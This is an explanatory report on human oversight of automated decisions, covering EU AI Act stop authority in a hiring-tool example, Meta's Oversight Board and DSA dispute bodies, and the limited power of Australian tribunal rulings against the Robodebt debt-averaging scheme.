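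A safer option for the retailer is to leave the tool alone and have staff read every application that shows a break of more than a year, whatever the score. This changes only the decision protocol. At five minutes each, 400 applications take about 33 hours. Schnurr includes human oversight arrangements among the changes that can affect a system's risks, but an extra reading by a competent person is unlikely to create a new risk.

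### Stop authority in practice

The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) in May 2026, describes what an organisation would need to do to make a stop button usable. It includes a formal mechanism that lets operators pause or halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". The EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority, after factories where any worker can halt the assembly line. Under the checklist, the job description should also state explicitly that operators may override decisions.

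The EDPS wrote the checklist so that EU institutions could assess themselves, and it is not a formal test of compliance. A recruiter at a private retailer could not rely on it in a dispute with her manager. But it is more specific about authority than Article 26, and a company could copy it into its own procedures.

Stopping a system creates work immediately. If the retailer suspends the tool, reading all 3,000 applications at five minutes each would take 250 hours, more than six weeks for one full-time recruiter. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback and how long to use it while developers fix the fault. The fallback can be fully manual or combine automated processing with a manual check. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS checklist,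 recommends deciding who may pause the system and how quickly they can do it.

The EDPS also recommends a documented process for resolving disagreements between two overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence in its answer. The process includes a tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management. The second kind of dispute is risky because the confidence score is itself an output of the software, and the hiring tool could report high confidence about an applicant whose career break it had misjudged. The checklist also does not specify which answer stands while managers decide, so it leaves open whether the override is binding.

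Organisations should record and analyse every override. After a failure, they should carry out a root-cause analysis, a step-by-step search for the underlying fault, which the checklist places under the heading "systemic reviews, not scapegoating". In the hiring case, six overrides logged with the reason "career break" would reveal the penalty fairly quickly. DLA Piper adds that repeated successful appeals should lead organisations to fix the tool as well as correct the individual decisions. The checklist has no item on finding people harmed by earlier decisions, so an organisation could complete the analysis and fix the tool without contacting the 84.

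The EDPS also warns against using overseers to compensate for a poor system. If a system needs frequent intervention to work properly, the organisation should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks.

### Should reviewers change the rules themselves?

The recruiter understands the fault better than the vendor's engineers do. She knows that a year at home with a baby has no bearing on whether someone can run a till, and she could delete the penalty for it this afternoon if the software let her edit its rules. The engineers might take a month, which matters to the applicants who are waiting, and they might not agree that there is a problem.

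But she has seen only six of the 3,000 cases. The penalty might share a variable with another rule, such as one that checks whether a safety certificate is still valid, and deleting it could break both. Nobody would know until the next batch of applicants arrived. Recruiters in 20 branches could also soon be running 20 inconsistent versions of the tool.

Even a tested improvement to one system can make another perform worse. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system then receives estimates outside the range its maker validated, and may perform worse although nobody has changed it. A ward nurse editing one of these systems could hardly foresee the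 effect on the other.

The ICO's guidance warns that inappropriate actions by reviewers can corrupt an AI system and introduce errors "which would not have existed otherwise". It advises organisations to keep the provider's and the deployer's review processes separate, log what reviewers do, test the process on a sample of decisions and be able to reopen the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer.

Reviewers can have this effect without editing the code. Some systems learn from feedback, so a reviewer's overrides become training data that affects later scores. If a vendor has just removed a penalty for career breaks, a recruiter who distrusts them could reintroduce it by repeatedly rejecting highly ranked candidates who have taken one. Under the Act, such learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them in its initial assessment.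 An organisation that retrains on overrides therefore needs to check them first, much as it would check a change to the code.

The alternative is to let the reviewer trigger a change that other people must make and test. She reports the fault, as suggested earlier for the lender's reviewer, and the engineers have to investigate, respond by a deadline and explain any refusal. They test the new version on last season's applications before releasing it. This is slower than direct editing, and speed is the main argument for direct editing, but speed matters less if the reviewer can also stop the system or send the affected group to a manual check. With the 33 hours of reading in place, waiting a month for the vendor would do little damage.

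The recipient of a trigger can ignore it. A vendor with hundreds of customers has little reason to hurry for one, and the Act does not entitle the recruiter to an answer. The ICO expects reviewers to be able to influence senior managers, which would help inside the retailer but not with the vendor. A retailer could put a response time in its contract with the vendor. It could also negotiate a tested range of settings, so that its recruiters can make some changes themselves that stay within the vendor's assessment.

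### Approving a result and shaping it

A reviewer can also contribute knowledge of a case without changing the rules for anyone else. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements using a concept from the theory of computation. An "oracle machine" is a program that can pause to query an outside source, which here is a person.

Let *x* be an application, let *g* and *h* be calculations by the software, and let *f* be the person's judgement.

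- In trivial monitoring, the result is *g*(*x*) or nothing. The person can stop the process but cannot otherwise affect the answer.
- In endpoint action, the result is *f*(*h*(*x*)). The software does its part, and the person then makes the final decision.
- In involved interaction, the software computes something, asks the person, uses the reply in its next step and may ask again. There can be any number of rounds before a result appears.

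A recruiter who can only accept the tool's shortlist or switch it off is doing trivial monitoring, even if the stop button works well. If she receives the scores and chooses whom to interview, she has endpoint action, which is roughly the power to override in Article 14. In an involved interaction, the tool would show her a 14-month gap in an applicant's work history and prompt her to explain it. She would enter "parental leave", and the tool would recalculate that applicant's score without the penalty. The correction would use her knowledge but would not change the next applicant's score.

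Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for reliability, because the person can catch problems before there is a final answer. It is also less predictable, since each reply can change how the calculation proceeds. They argue that such a system unavoidably involves a trade-off between explainability and clear responsibility. If the recruiter answers four questions and the tool still ranks the applicant too low, it is hard to tell whose mistake it was. In their view, the Act and Article 22 of the GDPR only partly account for these differences.

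Answering a question about each of 400 career breaks takes time, and a busy recruiter may start clicking through the questions without considering them. The arrangement also depends on the software flagging the right things. If the tool had not flagged career breaks, the recruiter would never have had a chance to explain one.

### What a rejected applicant can claim

Article 86 of the Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure.

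Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a retailer could not avoid it by having a recruiter approve each rejection. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it may have limited practical effect given the GDPR's equivalent, according to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

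It is also unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The amended Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act generally applies and postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it already applies. A retailer could reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, and that no system is legally high-risk until then.

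An explanation does not reverse the decision it explains. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Both assume that another law provides the remedy. The AI Act itself adds only a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains. The authority can act against the tool, but the Act does not let it award the applicant a job, a new decision or damages.

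In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law on damages, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October.

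The directive would have helped the 90 applicants only partly. Its presumption concerned the link between the company's fault and the tool's low score, which the vendor's own tests would show anyway. Each applicant would still have had to prove that the score had harmed her. Suppose the retailer had 60 jobs to fill. On a fair shortlist of 690 people, each would have had about a 9% chance of a job, so roughly eight of the 90 missed out because of the penalty, and nobody can tell which eight.

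Applicants must therefore rely on national discrimination law or on Article 82 of the GDPR. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed job alone. Article 2(11) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does allow the EU and its member states to adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. The Platform Work Directive already obliges platforms to modify or discontinue some faulty systems.

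## Meta's Oversight Board and Europe's dispute bodies: rulings on posts, advice on rules

A recruiter who reports a fault in a hiring tool has no right to an answer under the AI Act. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has promised to answer one outside reviewer, the Oversight Board. The company announced the Board in 2018, and academics, journalists and civil society figures have sat on it since 2020. They can order Meta to restore or remove a post, but can only give advice on its rules and software. Meta must respond to that advice publicly but may reject it.

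The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services, gives users in the EU other options. They can complain to the platform and can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform even on the post itself.

### How a removed post reaches the Board

Suppose Meta's software wrongly classifies a medical photograph as pornography and removes it. The user must first appeal to Meta. If Meta stands by the removal and the post is eligible, the user receives a reference number and has 15 days to appeal to the Oversight Board under its bylaws (2025). In the appeal, the user can explain why they posted the photograph and why Meta was wrong to remove it.

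A committee of Board members normally has up to 90 days to decide whether to take a case. The Board aims to rule within 90 days of announcing that it has taken the case, and Meta then has seven days to carry out the ruling. A case that uses all of this time takes just over six months, not counting the appeal to Meta. In urgent cases, the Board can rule within 30 days.

Nobody has a right to a ruling from the Board. It looks for cases that could guide many future decisions, so it may turn down a user whose post Meta plainly removed by mistake. It cannot review private messages, anything on WhatsApp or decisions about intellectual property.

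### What Meta has agreed to obey

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) gives it five powers over the cases it takes. It can ask Meta for information, interpret Meta's content rules, tell Meta to allow or remove content, tell Meta to keep or reverse a label that led to a penalty, and publish its reasons. One such label is "graphic violence", which puts a warning screen over a post. The Board has only the powers that the charter expressly defines.

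The Board therefore cannot award money. A baker who loses a week's orders because Meta wrongly removed her advertisement could at most get the advertisement back. The charter allows Meta to offer the Board further "technical remedies", but Meta would choose whether to do so, and the term would hardly cover compensation.

| Subject | What Meta must do | What Meta can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| The post in the case | Follow the ruling within seven days, unless that could break the law | Nothing else |
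| Identical posts in a parallel context | Look for them and assess whether it can treat them the same way | Whether it has the technical and operational capacity |
| Recommendations on rules and software | Consider them and respond publicly within 60 days | Whether to adopt them |
| Requests for information | Supply what the Board reasonably needs | Whether a request is reasonable, feasible and lawful |

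The duty on identical posts is the nearest the Board comes to mass reversal, and it is fairly narrow. Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021) described these posts as identical and "made with similar sentiment and context". A copy of the medical photograph posted by another health campaign would qualify, but a different photograph of the same symptoms would not, even if the same software had removed both for the same reason.

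No statute obliges Meta to follow the Board. Meta accepted these duties voluntarily, but the governing documents make them difficult to withdraw. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, most of the Board and most of the individual trustees who oversee its funding. Meta can rewrite the bylaws about its own duties after consulting the Board, if the managers of the company that runs the Board consent. But it can take away an authority the Board's members already have only if two thirds of them agree. The members cannot vote to make their recommendations binding.

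### Breast cancer photographs in Brazil

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted pictures of breast cancer symptoms as part of a campaign called Pink October. Several showed nipples, and Facebook's software removed the post for nudity. The Oversight Board found that the removal violated Facebook's own rules, which made an exception for breast cancer awareness.

After the Board selected the case in December, Facebook restored the post, then asked the Board to dismiss the case. According to Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions*, the Board refused because a "lack of proper human oversight" raised human rights concerns. It overturned the removal on 28 January 2021. The post was already back, so the binding order required nothing more, and Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* records that the company took no further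 action. The Board's decision to take the case had already helped the user several weeks before the ruling.

In an update to *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020) after the ruling, Facebook promised to review identical content with parallel context. Such a review could find other copies of the Brazilian pictures, but not the photographs that other patients and clinics had taken themselves, which the same software was presumably removing too.

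Only the recommendations could help those people. The Board advised Facebook to improve its detection of text in images, so that software would recognise the words "breast cancer" in a picture. It also advised Facebook to let users appeal automated decisions to a human, and to keep auditing a statistically representative sample of automated removals to "reverse and learn from enforcement mistakes".

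The audit would find errors that nobody had appealed. Suppose, using invented figures, that software removes 100,000 posts for nudity in a month, and staff check a random 1,000 of them and find 50 mistakes. Meta could then estimate that it had wrongly removed 5,000 posts, give or take 1,350. It could restore the 50 at once, but to restore the rest it would have to work out what the 50 had in common and search for it. The Board's recommendation, as worded, does not clearly require that.

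Meta responded to the first recommendation with new software for recognising health content. In one 28-day period in 2023, the software sent an extra 1,000 posts related to breast cancer to human reviewers instead of removing them, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years. At that rate, about 13,000 posts a year would get human review because of advice Meta was free to ignore. The 1,000 figure does not show how many of these posts the reviewers restored, or how many similar posts the software still removed without review.

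Some mistakes continued. In *Breast Self Exam* (2024), a later case about similar content, the Oversight Board again cited both the detection and audit recommendations.

### A cartoon in the matching bank

Software can also repeat a human reviewer's mistake. When Meta's reviewers decide that an image breaks the rules, they can add it to a bank, and software then removes every copy it recognises. In a 2022 case, the bank contained a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that broke no rule. Restoring one user's copy would not have stopped the software from removing the next person's, because the cartoon would still have been in the bank.

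The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess any banked image whose removal users often appealed successfully, and take it out of the bank as soon as somebody found that it was allowed. Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and introduced a way to detect sudden spikes in wrongly matched content. Successful appeals thus became a sign of a fault in the system, and an appeals officer in a benefit agency might find a faulty matching rule in the same way. The method depends on enough people appealing, so it will work better for a popular cartoon than for an image that a dozen people share.

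### Who counts the recommendations

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). How many it had carried out is less clear. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 317 recommendations and said that 74%, or about 235, were implemented, in progress or, by Meta's account, work it already did. A few months later, the Board's five-year report said that Meta had "implemented" 75% of more than 300. The percentages are so close that the later one probably also includes unfinished work.

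Meta and the Oversight Board both track whether Meta carries out the Board's recommendations. According to the Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, a committee of Board members assesses progress using public and internal Meta data. It sorts recommendations into seven categories, the highest of which requires published information that demonstrates the change. A lower category covers cases in which Meta says it has acted, or was already doing what the Board wanted, but has published nothing to prove it.

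Meta's own labels are looser. Meta says it counts a recommendation as "complete" after full or partial implementation, and that it owes no further update if it decides it already does the work. The appendix to its report on the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations. Meta lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and two as needing no further updates. Of the 30 about enforcement, the ones most likely to concern software, seven were complete. The appendix presumably leaves out recommendations that Meta finished earlier, so these shares are not comparable with the 75%.

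None of these counts measures what the recommendations achieved. A new page in Meta's help centre and a rebuilt image classifier each count as one recommendation. Even a recommendation that Meta adopts may not prevent the next error. The Board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gives prominent accounts an extra review before Meta acts against them, and Meta changed how it draws up the list of accounts. In October 2026, after Meta wrongly acted against an Instagram account of the American "No Kings" protest movement, the Board asked why the movement's accounts were not on the list (Prokerala, *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, 2026). The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) raised this in a public statement, which does not bind Meta.

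The Board's rulings are a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong. It overturned four of Facebook's decisions in its first set of judgments, but it selects difficult and influential cases. It also issues summary decisions in cases where Meta has already admitted a mistake. Its overturn rate would therefore probably be high even if Meta's moderation were excellent.

### Accounts, deepfakes and funding in 2025 and 2026

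In June 2026 the Board ruled for the first time on a disabled account. Meta had permanently closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers and had itself referred the case to the Board. The Oversight Board (2026) upheld the ban because the account had posted severe threats against a journalist, but it had concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that users had complained of a lack of human oversight, even on appeal.

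In its full decision, the Oversight Board (2026) recommends telling users what part automation played, letting them give written reasons when they appeal, and prioritising human review in edge cases. These measures are close to the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Board can only advise Meta to adopt them.

The ruling did not open the Board to everyone who loses an account. Under the June 2025 bylaws, users can appeal about individual posts, photos, videos and comments, and profiles are listed as something they may be able to appeal about in future. The bylaws also require a person to have an active Facebook or Instagram account to appeal, which is a problem for someone whose only account Meta has just closed.

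The Board has taken on more work involving AI-generated content. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Board told Facebook to take down two deepfakes, one of a councillor in Scotland and the other of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations. Meta had to remove the deepfakes but could decide for itself what to do about its rules.

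Meta pays for the Board through a trust and cannot take back money it has already committed, which protects the members from losing their budget over one unpopular ruling. The protection is weaker over several years, because Meta decides how much to give next. In December 2025 the Board had funding up to 2027. *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (Perez, 2026) reports that it has since received enough to continue through 2028.

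### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the DSA requires all but the smallest platforms to let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision. Users can challenge a platform's decision to remove or restrict a post, suspend an account, or leave up something they reported. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

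This right to human involvement is wider than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, because a user does not have to show that losing the post had a significant effect. But the duty belongs to the platform. Article 20 does not specify what the employee who handles the complaint must be able to change, and it does not require the platform to look for other posts removed because of the same fault.

Under Article 21 of the DSA, a user can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement. Although its role is set by law, it has less formal power over a post than Meta's Oversight Board, whose role rests on a promise by the company. Users can still go to court, and Article 54 lets them seek compensation for damage that a platform caused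 by breaching its duties.

### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

One certified body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user without having seen the content, which it calls a default decision.

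Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, could accept about half of them, and made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. Some figures in the table below are approximate, and the number of defaults about accounts is the total minus the others.

| Dispute | Accepted | Default decisions | Decided after review | Platform overturned on review |
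|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | More than 5,000 | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Content removed | About 2,000 | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| All disputes | 12,400 | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

Adding the defaults to the cases that users won on review would give an overturn rate of 88%. The headline figure from Appeals Centre Europe's first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025, also counted defaults. More than three quarters of the centre's decisions went against the platforms, defaults included, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. In that period the centre received nearly 10,000 disputes and could accept more than 3,300.

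A default shows only that the platform did not send the content, not whether its decision was right. This matters most for suspended accounts, where nearly all disputes ended in a default for the user, but the centre agreed with the platform about two thirds of the time when it could examine the content. The centre did fewer than 150 of these reviews, and the platforms chose what to send, so the true rate could be quite different.

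The 59% also isn't the platforms' general error rate, because users decide what to dispute and campaign groups submitted many cases at once. About half of all reviews concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up.

Platforms do not consistently tell the centre whether they have followed its decisions, so there is no overall compliance rate. Some do comply. Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture in March 2026, after a dispute that began in December, and TikTok carried out a decision in favour of a suspended Romanian user. But the centre reviewed more than 1,000 disputes from three civil society groups and overturned the platform in 68% of them, or at least 680. It knew of only a handful of these decisions that platforms had implemented. In the other cases, the platforms had rejected the decision or not replied.

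Appeals Centre Europe does not include general observations about policy in its decisions, so it gives platforms less advice than the Oversight Board does. But it can also provide evidence to regulators. In March 2026 the European Commission and the board of national regulators invited it to contribute to a report on systemic risks, and it sent them cases from the three groups. Very large platforms must by law reduce such risks, and the DSA lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions as one way to do so. The Commission can fine a platform that neglects this duty up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission, which has binding powers over the whole system, could therefore use a few hundred ignored decisions as evidence, although nobody has to open a case because of them.

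### Is advice enough?

The Board's supporters, including Meta and the Board itself, see recommendations as the way to reach people who never appeal. The five-year report gives some measurements. "Marg bar Khamenei", a slogan from the 2022 protests in Iran, can mean "death to" or "down with" the country's Supreme Leader. After Meta accepted that protesters were not using it as a threat, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the same set of pages, groups and accounts. Meta also relaxed its treatment of "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other single word. The daily number of posts that contained the word and drew more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%. These figures only compare before and after, so events in the news may explain part of the increases, but a ruling on a single post could not have had an effect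 of that size.

There are also reasons to leave the final decision on recommendations to Meta. The Board's members are not engineers, and they see a small and unusual selection of cases, like the recruiter who wanted to edit the hiring tool. If their recommendations were binding, at most 40 unelected people could set speech rules for billions of users.

Critics answer that Meta is no more accountable to those users and still controls the rules that cause the errors. Jan Penfrat of EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argues in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* that moderation on Meta's platforms has got worse since the Board began. He thinks effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with "the power to actually make systemic changes".

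The events of 2025 support his point about control. In January Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and dropped some of its restrictions on insulting gay people and women. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the company also stopped scanning for "less severe" violations and aimed its automated systems at content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. In April, after the new rules had taken effect, the Board called the fact-checking decision hasty and made 17 recommendations about the overhaul.

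Penfrat's argument explains the breast cancer case less convincingly, because Meta's rules allowed the photographs and the software removed them by mistake. Meta could keep full control of its rules and still let the Board issue binding orders to audit automated removals and restore posts that those rules permit. The members recommended much of this work in January 2021. The power to order it would have helped other patients whose photographs the software removed, but it would not have affected the 2025 overhaul, when Meta changed the rules themselves.

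## Australia's Robodebt: single reversals that did not stop the scheme

Meta has to obey its Oversight Board about a single post but may reject the Board's advice on rules and software. Members of an Australian tribunal had a similar power over welfare debts, though theirs came from statute. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to claim money back from people who had received benefits. Tribunal members cancelled some of these debts because the calculation behind them was wrong, but the government kept using it for everyone else.

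The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Much of what is known about the reviewers comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that could compel witnesses to testify.

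### How averaging created a debt

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through Centrelink, its welfare service. The amount depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The software instead took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the period they covered, and compared the result with the income the person had reported to Centrelink.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half.

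| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Receives benefits | No | Yes |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The person correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the software counts A$1,000 of earnings in each of those fortnights. The size of the false debt depends on the benefit. An invented benefit might pay A$600 a fortnight, ignore the first A$150 of earnings and fall by 50 cents for every dollar above that. Someone earning nothing should then get A$600, and someone earning A$1,000 should get A$175. The software would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total, although the person owes nothing.

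Averaging can give the correct total. Under the same rule, a person who is on benefits all year and alternates between earning A$400 and A$800 should receive A$475 and then A$275. Averaging gives A$375 both times, for the same total. The method fails when people move on or off benefits during the year, or when their earnings vary so much that the benefit stops in some fortnights. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the Commission, noted on Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A mismatch was therefore a fair reason to question someone but not proof that they owed a debt.

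The department asked recipients to explain the discrepancy, but it put the burden of proof on them. Anyone who could not explain it owed the averaged amount. Because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, people might need payslips from a job they had left years before. The government then collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

### What people inside the departments could do

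Before Robodebt, staff examined such discrepancies by hand, according to the Commission's overview, excerpted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The scheme removed that step. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Terry Carney, a law professor who also sat on the tribunal, says the lack of human decision-makers made Robodebt automated decision-making. Nobody was in a position to routinely override the software before a debt took effect.

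The staff who dealt with recipients afterwards had little influence on the method. The Royal Commission recommended that managers consult frontline staff about new programmes and set up ways to review and answer their feedback, which suggests that consultation and feedback had worked badly.

A recipient could also ask the department to review a debt internally. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran those reviews, told the Commission she had never read a 2017 tribunal ruling that such debts could not be legally enforced (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). Her staff could presumably correct a single debt if the recipient produced payslips. But if they did not know that averaging was an unlawful basis for a debt, they would have had no reason to cancel the debt of a recipient who had lost their payslips.

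Other officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme started. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, DHS officials told two ministers in writing that, according to DSS, the plan needed a change in the law. One of them, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, approved further work on the plan. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging or legal risk, and said no legislation was needed. The Commission found that Morrison should have asked why the advice had changed.

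The warning had therefore already reached somebody who could have stopped the scheme or asked Parliament to make it lawful. Escalation still failed, because officials dropped the warning from the next document and the minister did not ask about it.

### The tribunal's rulings

A recipient who lost the internal review could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), an independent body that reviewed federal decisions. In this "merits review", an AAT member reconsidered the whole decision and could replace it. DHS had to follow the result in that recipient's case, so the member could cancel the debt. But the member could not order DHS to stop averaging or to reopen anyone else's debt.

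On 8 March 2017 Carney gave the first of five rulings against debts based on averaging. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records that Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, cited 424 cases when asked in Parliament about the Commission's findings on adverse tribunal rulings. Even if all 424 people had a debt cancelled, they would be about one in a thousand of those the scheme affected.

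Few outsiders could learn of the rulings, because the tribunal did not routinely publish social security decisions at the first level, where Carney sat. The files describe people's finances and sometimes their health, which is a reason not to publish them, but the tribunal could have removed the names. A legal aid lawyer with a client in the same position had no easy way to find out that a member had already rejected the method. Carney made his argument against the method publicly in a law journal article in 2018.

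The rulings did not set a precedent either. Another member could decide an identical case differently, and some did, so the outcome could depend on who heard the appeal. The Commission found 114 decisions that accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

An appeal by the department would have brought the case before the tribunal's second level, where decisions were public, and from there the Federal Court could have ruled on the law. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that the department did not appeal any of the decisions that wiped out robodebts for lack of evidence. One of Bundy's colleagues had warned in an email about a decision that reduced a debt to zero that if DHS did not appeal, "it will open up Pandora's box".

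DHS accepted the loss of individual debts but kept raising new ones in the same way. There can be innocent reasons not to appeal, because agencies often lose small cases and contesting each one would waste public money and put welfare recipients through a second hearing. But an agency that accepts a ruling on how the law works would normally change its practice.

This was also the cheapest course in the short term. The average claim under the scheme was about A$4,070 per person. Cancelling an average debt for each of 424 people would have cost the government about A$1.7 million, or 0.1% of what it was claiming, while losing a published appeal could have cost it the rest.

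Finally, the rulings did not reliably reach senior officials. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments set up systems to identify important tribunal decisions and bring them to the attention of senior staff (at DSS, the secretary). Officials could then no longer plead ignorance, but ignorance explains only part of what happened. Beach notes that the government maintained the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging and legal advice that it was unlawful.

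Crikey describes how the Coalition government had undermined the tribunal's independence and sidelined the Administrative Review Council, a separate body that oversaw it. The council might have noticed that tribunal members kept rejecting the same calculation, a pattern no single member was well placed to see.

### What officials kept from the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate a federal agency without a complaint and, unlike the tribunal, can examine a whole scheme. But it can only recommend remedies, such as changing a practice or paying compensation. The Dutch ombudsman urged compensation in the childcare benefits scandal.

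Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, led an investigation into Robodebt between January and April 2017. His report identified several flaws but did not call averaging unlawful, according to The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023). InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Glenn's draft had raised questions about legality, which the final version left out.

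Officials had not given the investigators the 2014 legal advice, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later examined how this happened. In the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), the investigating commissioner concludes that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or attempted to, partly by omitting the advice from the department's response to the first request. The NACC found that this was corrupt conduct but did not refer it for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*. The NACC also found that Morrison had not acted corruptly.

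The deception does not fully explain the Ombudsman's silence. Glenn told the Royal Commission that he had doubted the department's legal position anyway and should have referred the question to a tribunal. The Commission criticised the failure to seek or recommend outside legal advice and found that the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

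The investigation may therefore have helped the scheme survive. An outside reviewer who examines a system and does not mention its main fault gives the people running it something to cite in their defence. This is a particular risk for bodies that can only recommend, because they rely mostly on public credibility. If Glenn's report had stated that the legal basis was uncertain and asked for a ruling, DHS could still have refused, but the minister would have found it much harder to present the inquiry as reassuring.

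### How the scheme ended

By the end of 2016 Robodebt was under heavy public criticism. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017, but it lasted almost three more years.

In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded the case, and on 27 November Justice Davies made an order recording that the decision was legally irrational because no proper evidence supported the debt. Earlier that month, the government had announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and on 19 November the law firm Gordon Legal had begun a class action, a single case on behalf of everyone in the same position.

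Amato's case, like Carney's rulings, was formally about one person. But it took place in a public court, and DHS could not treat the court's view of the law as one tribunal member's opinion. The same reasoning also plainly applied to every other debt raised only by averaging. The class action then added a financial cost to continuing. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, since the announcement came before the order. But years of criticism had not ended the practice, and it stopped within weeks of when the government would have had to defend it in court.

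| Who | What they could order | What they could only recommend or report |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review staff | A change to one debt | A concern about the method, to their managers |
| Tribunal member | A change to one debt, or its cancellation | The reasons for the ruling |
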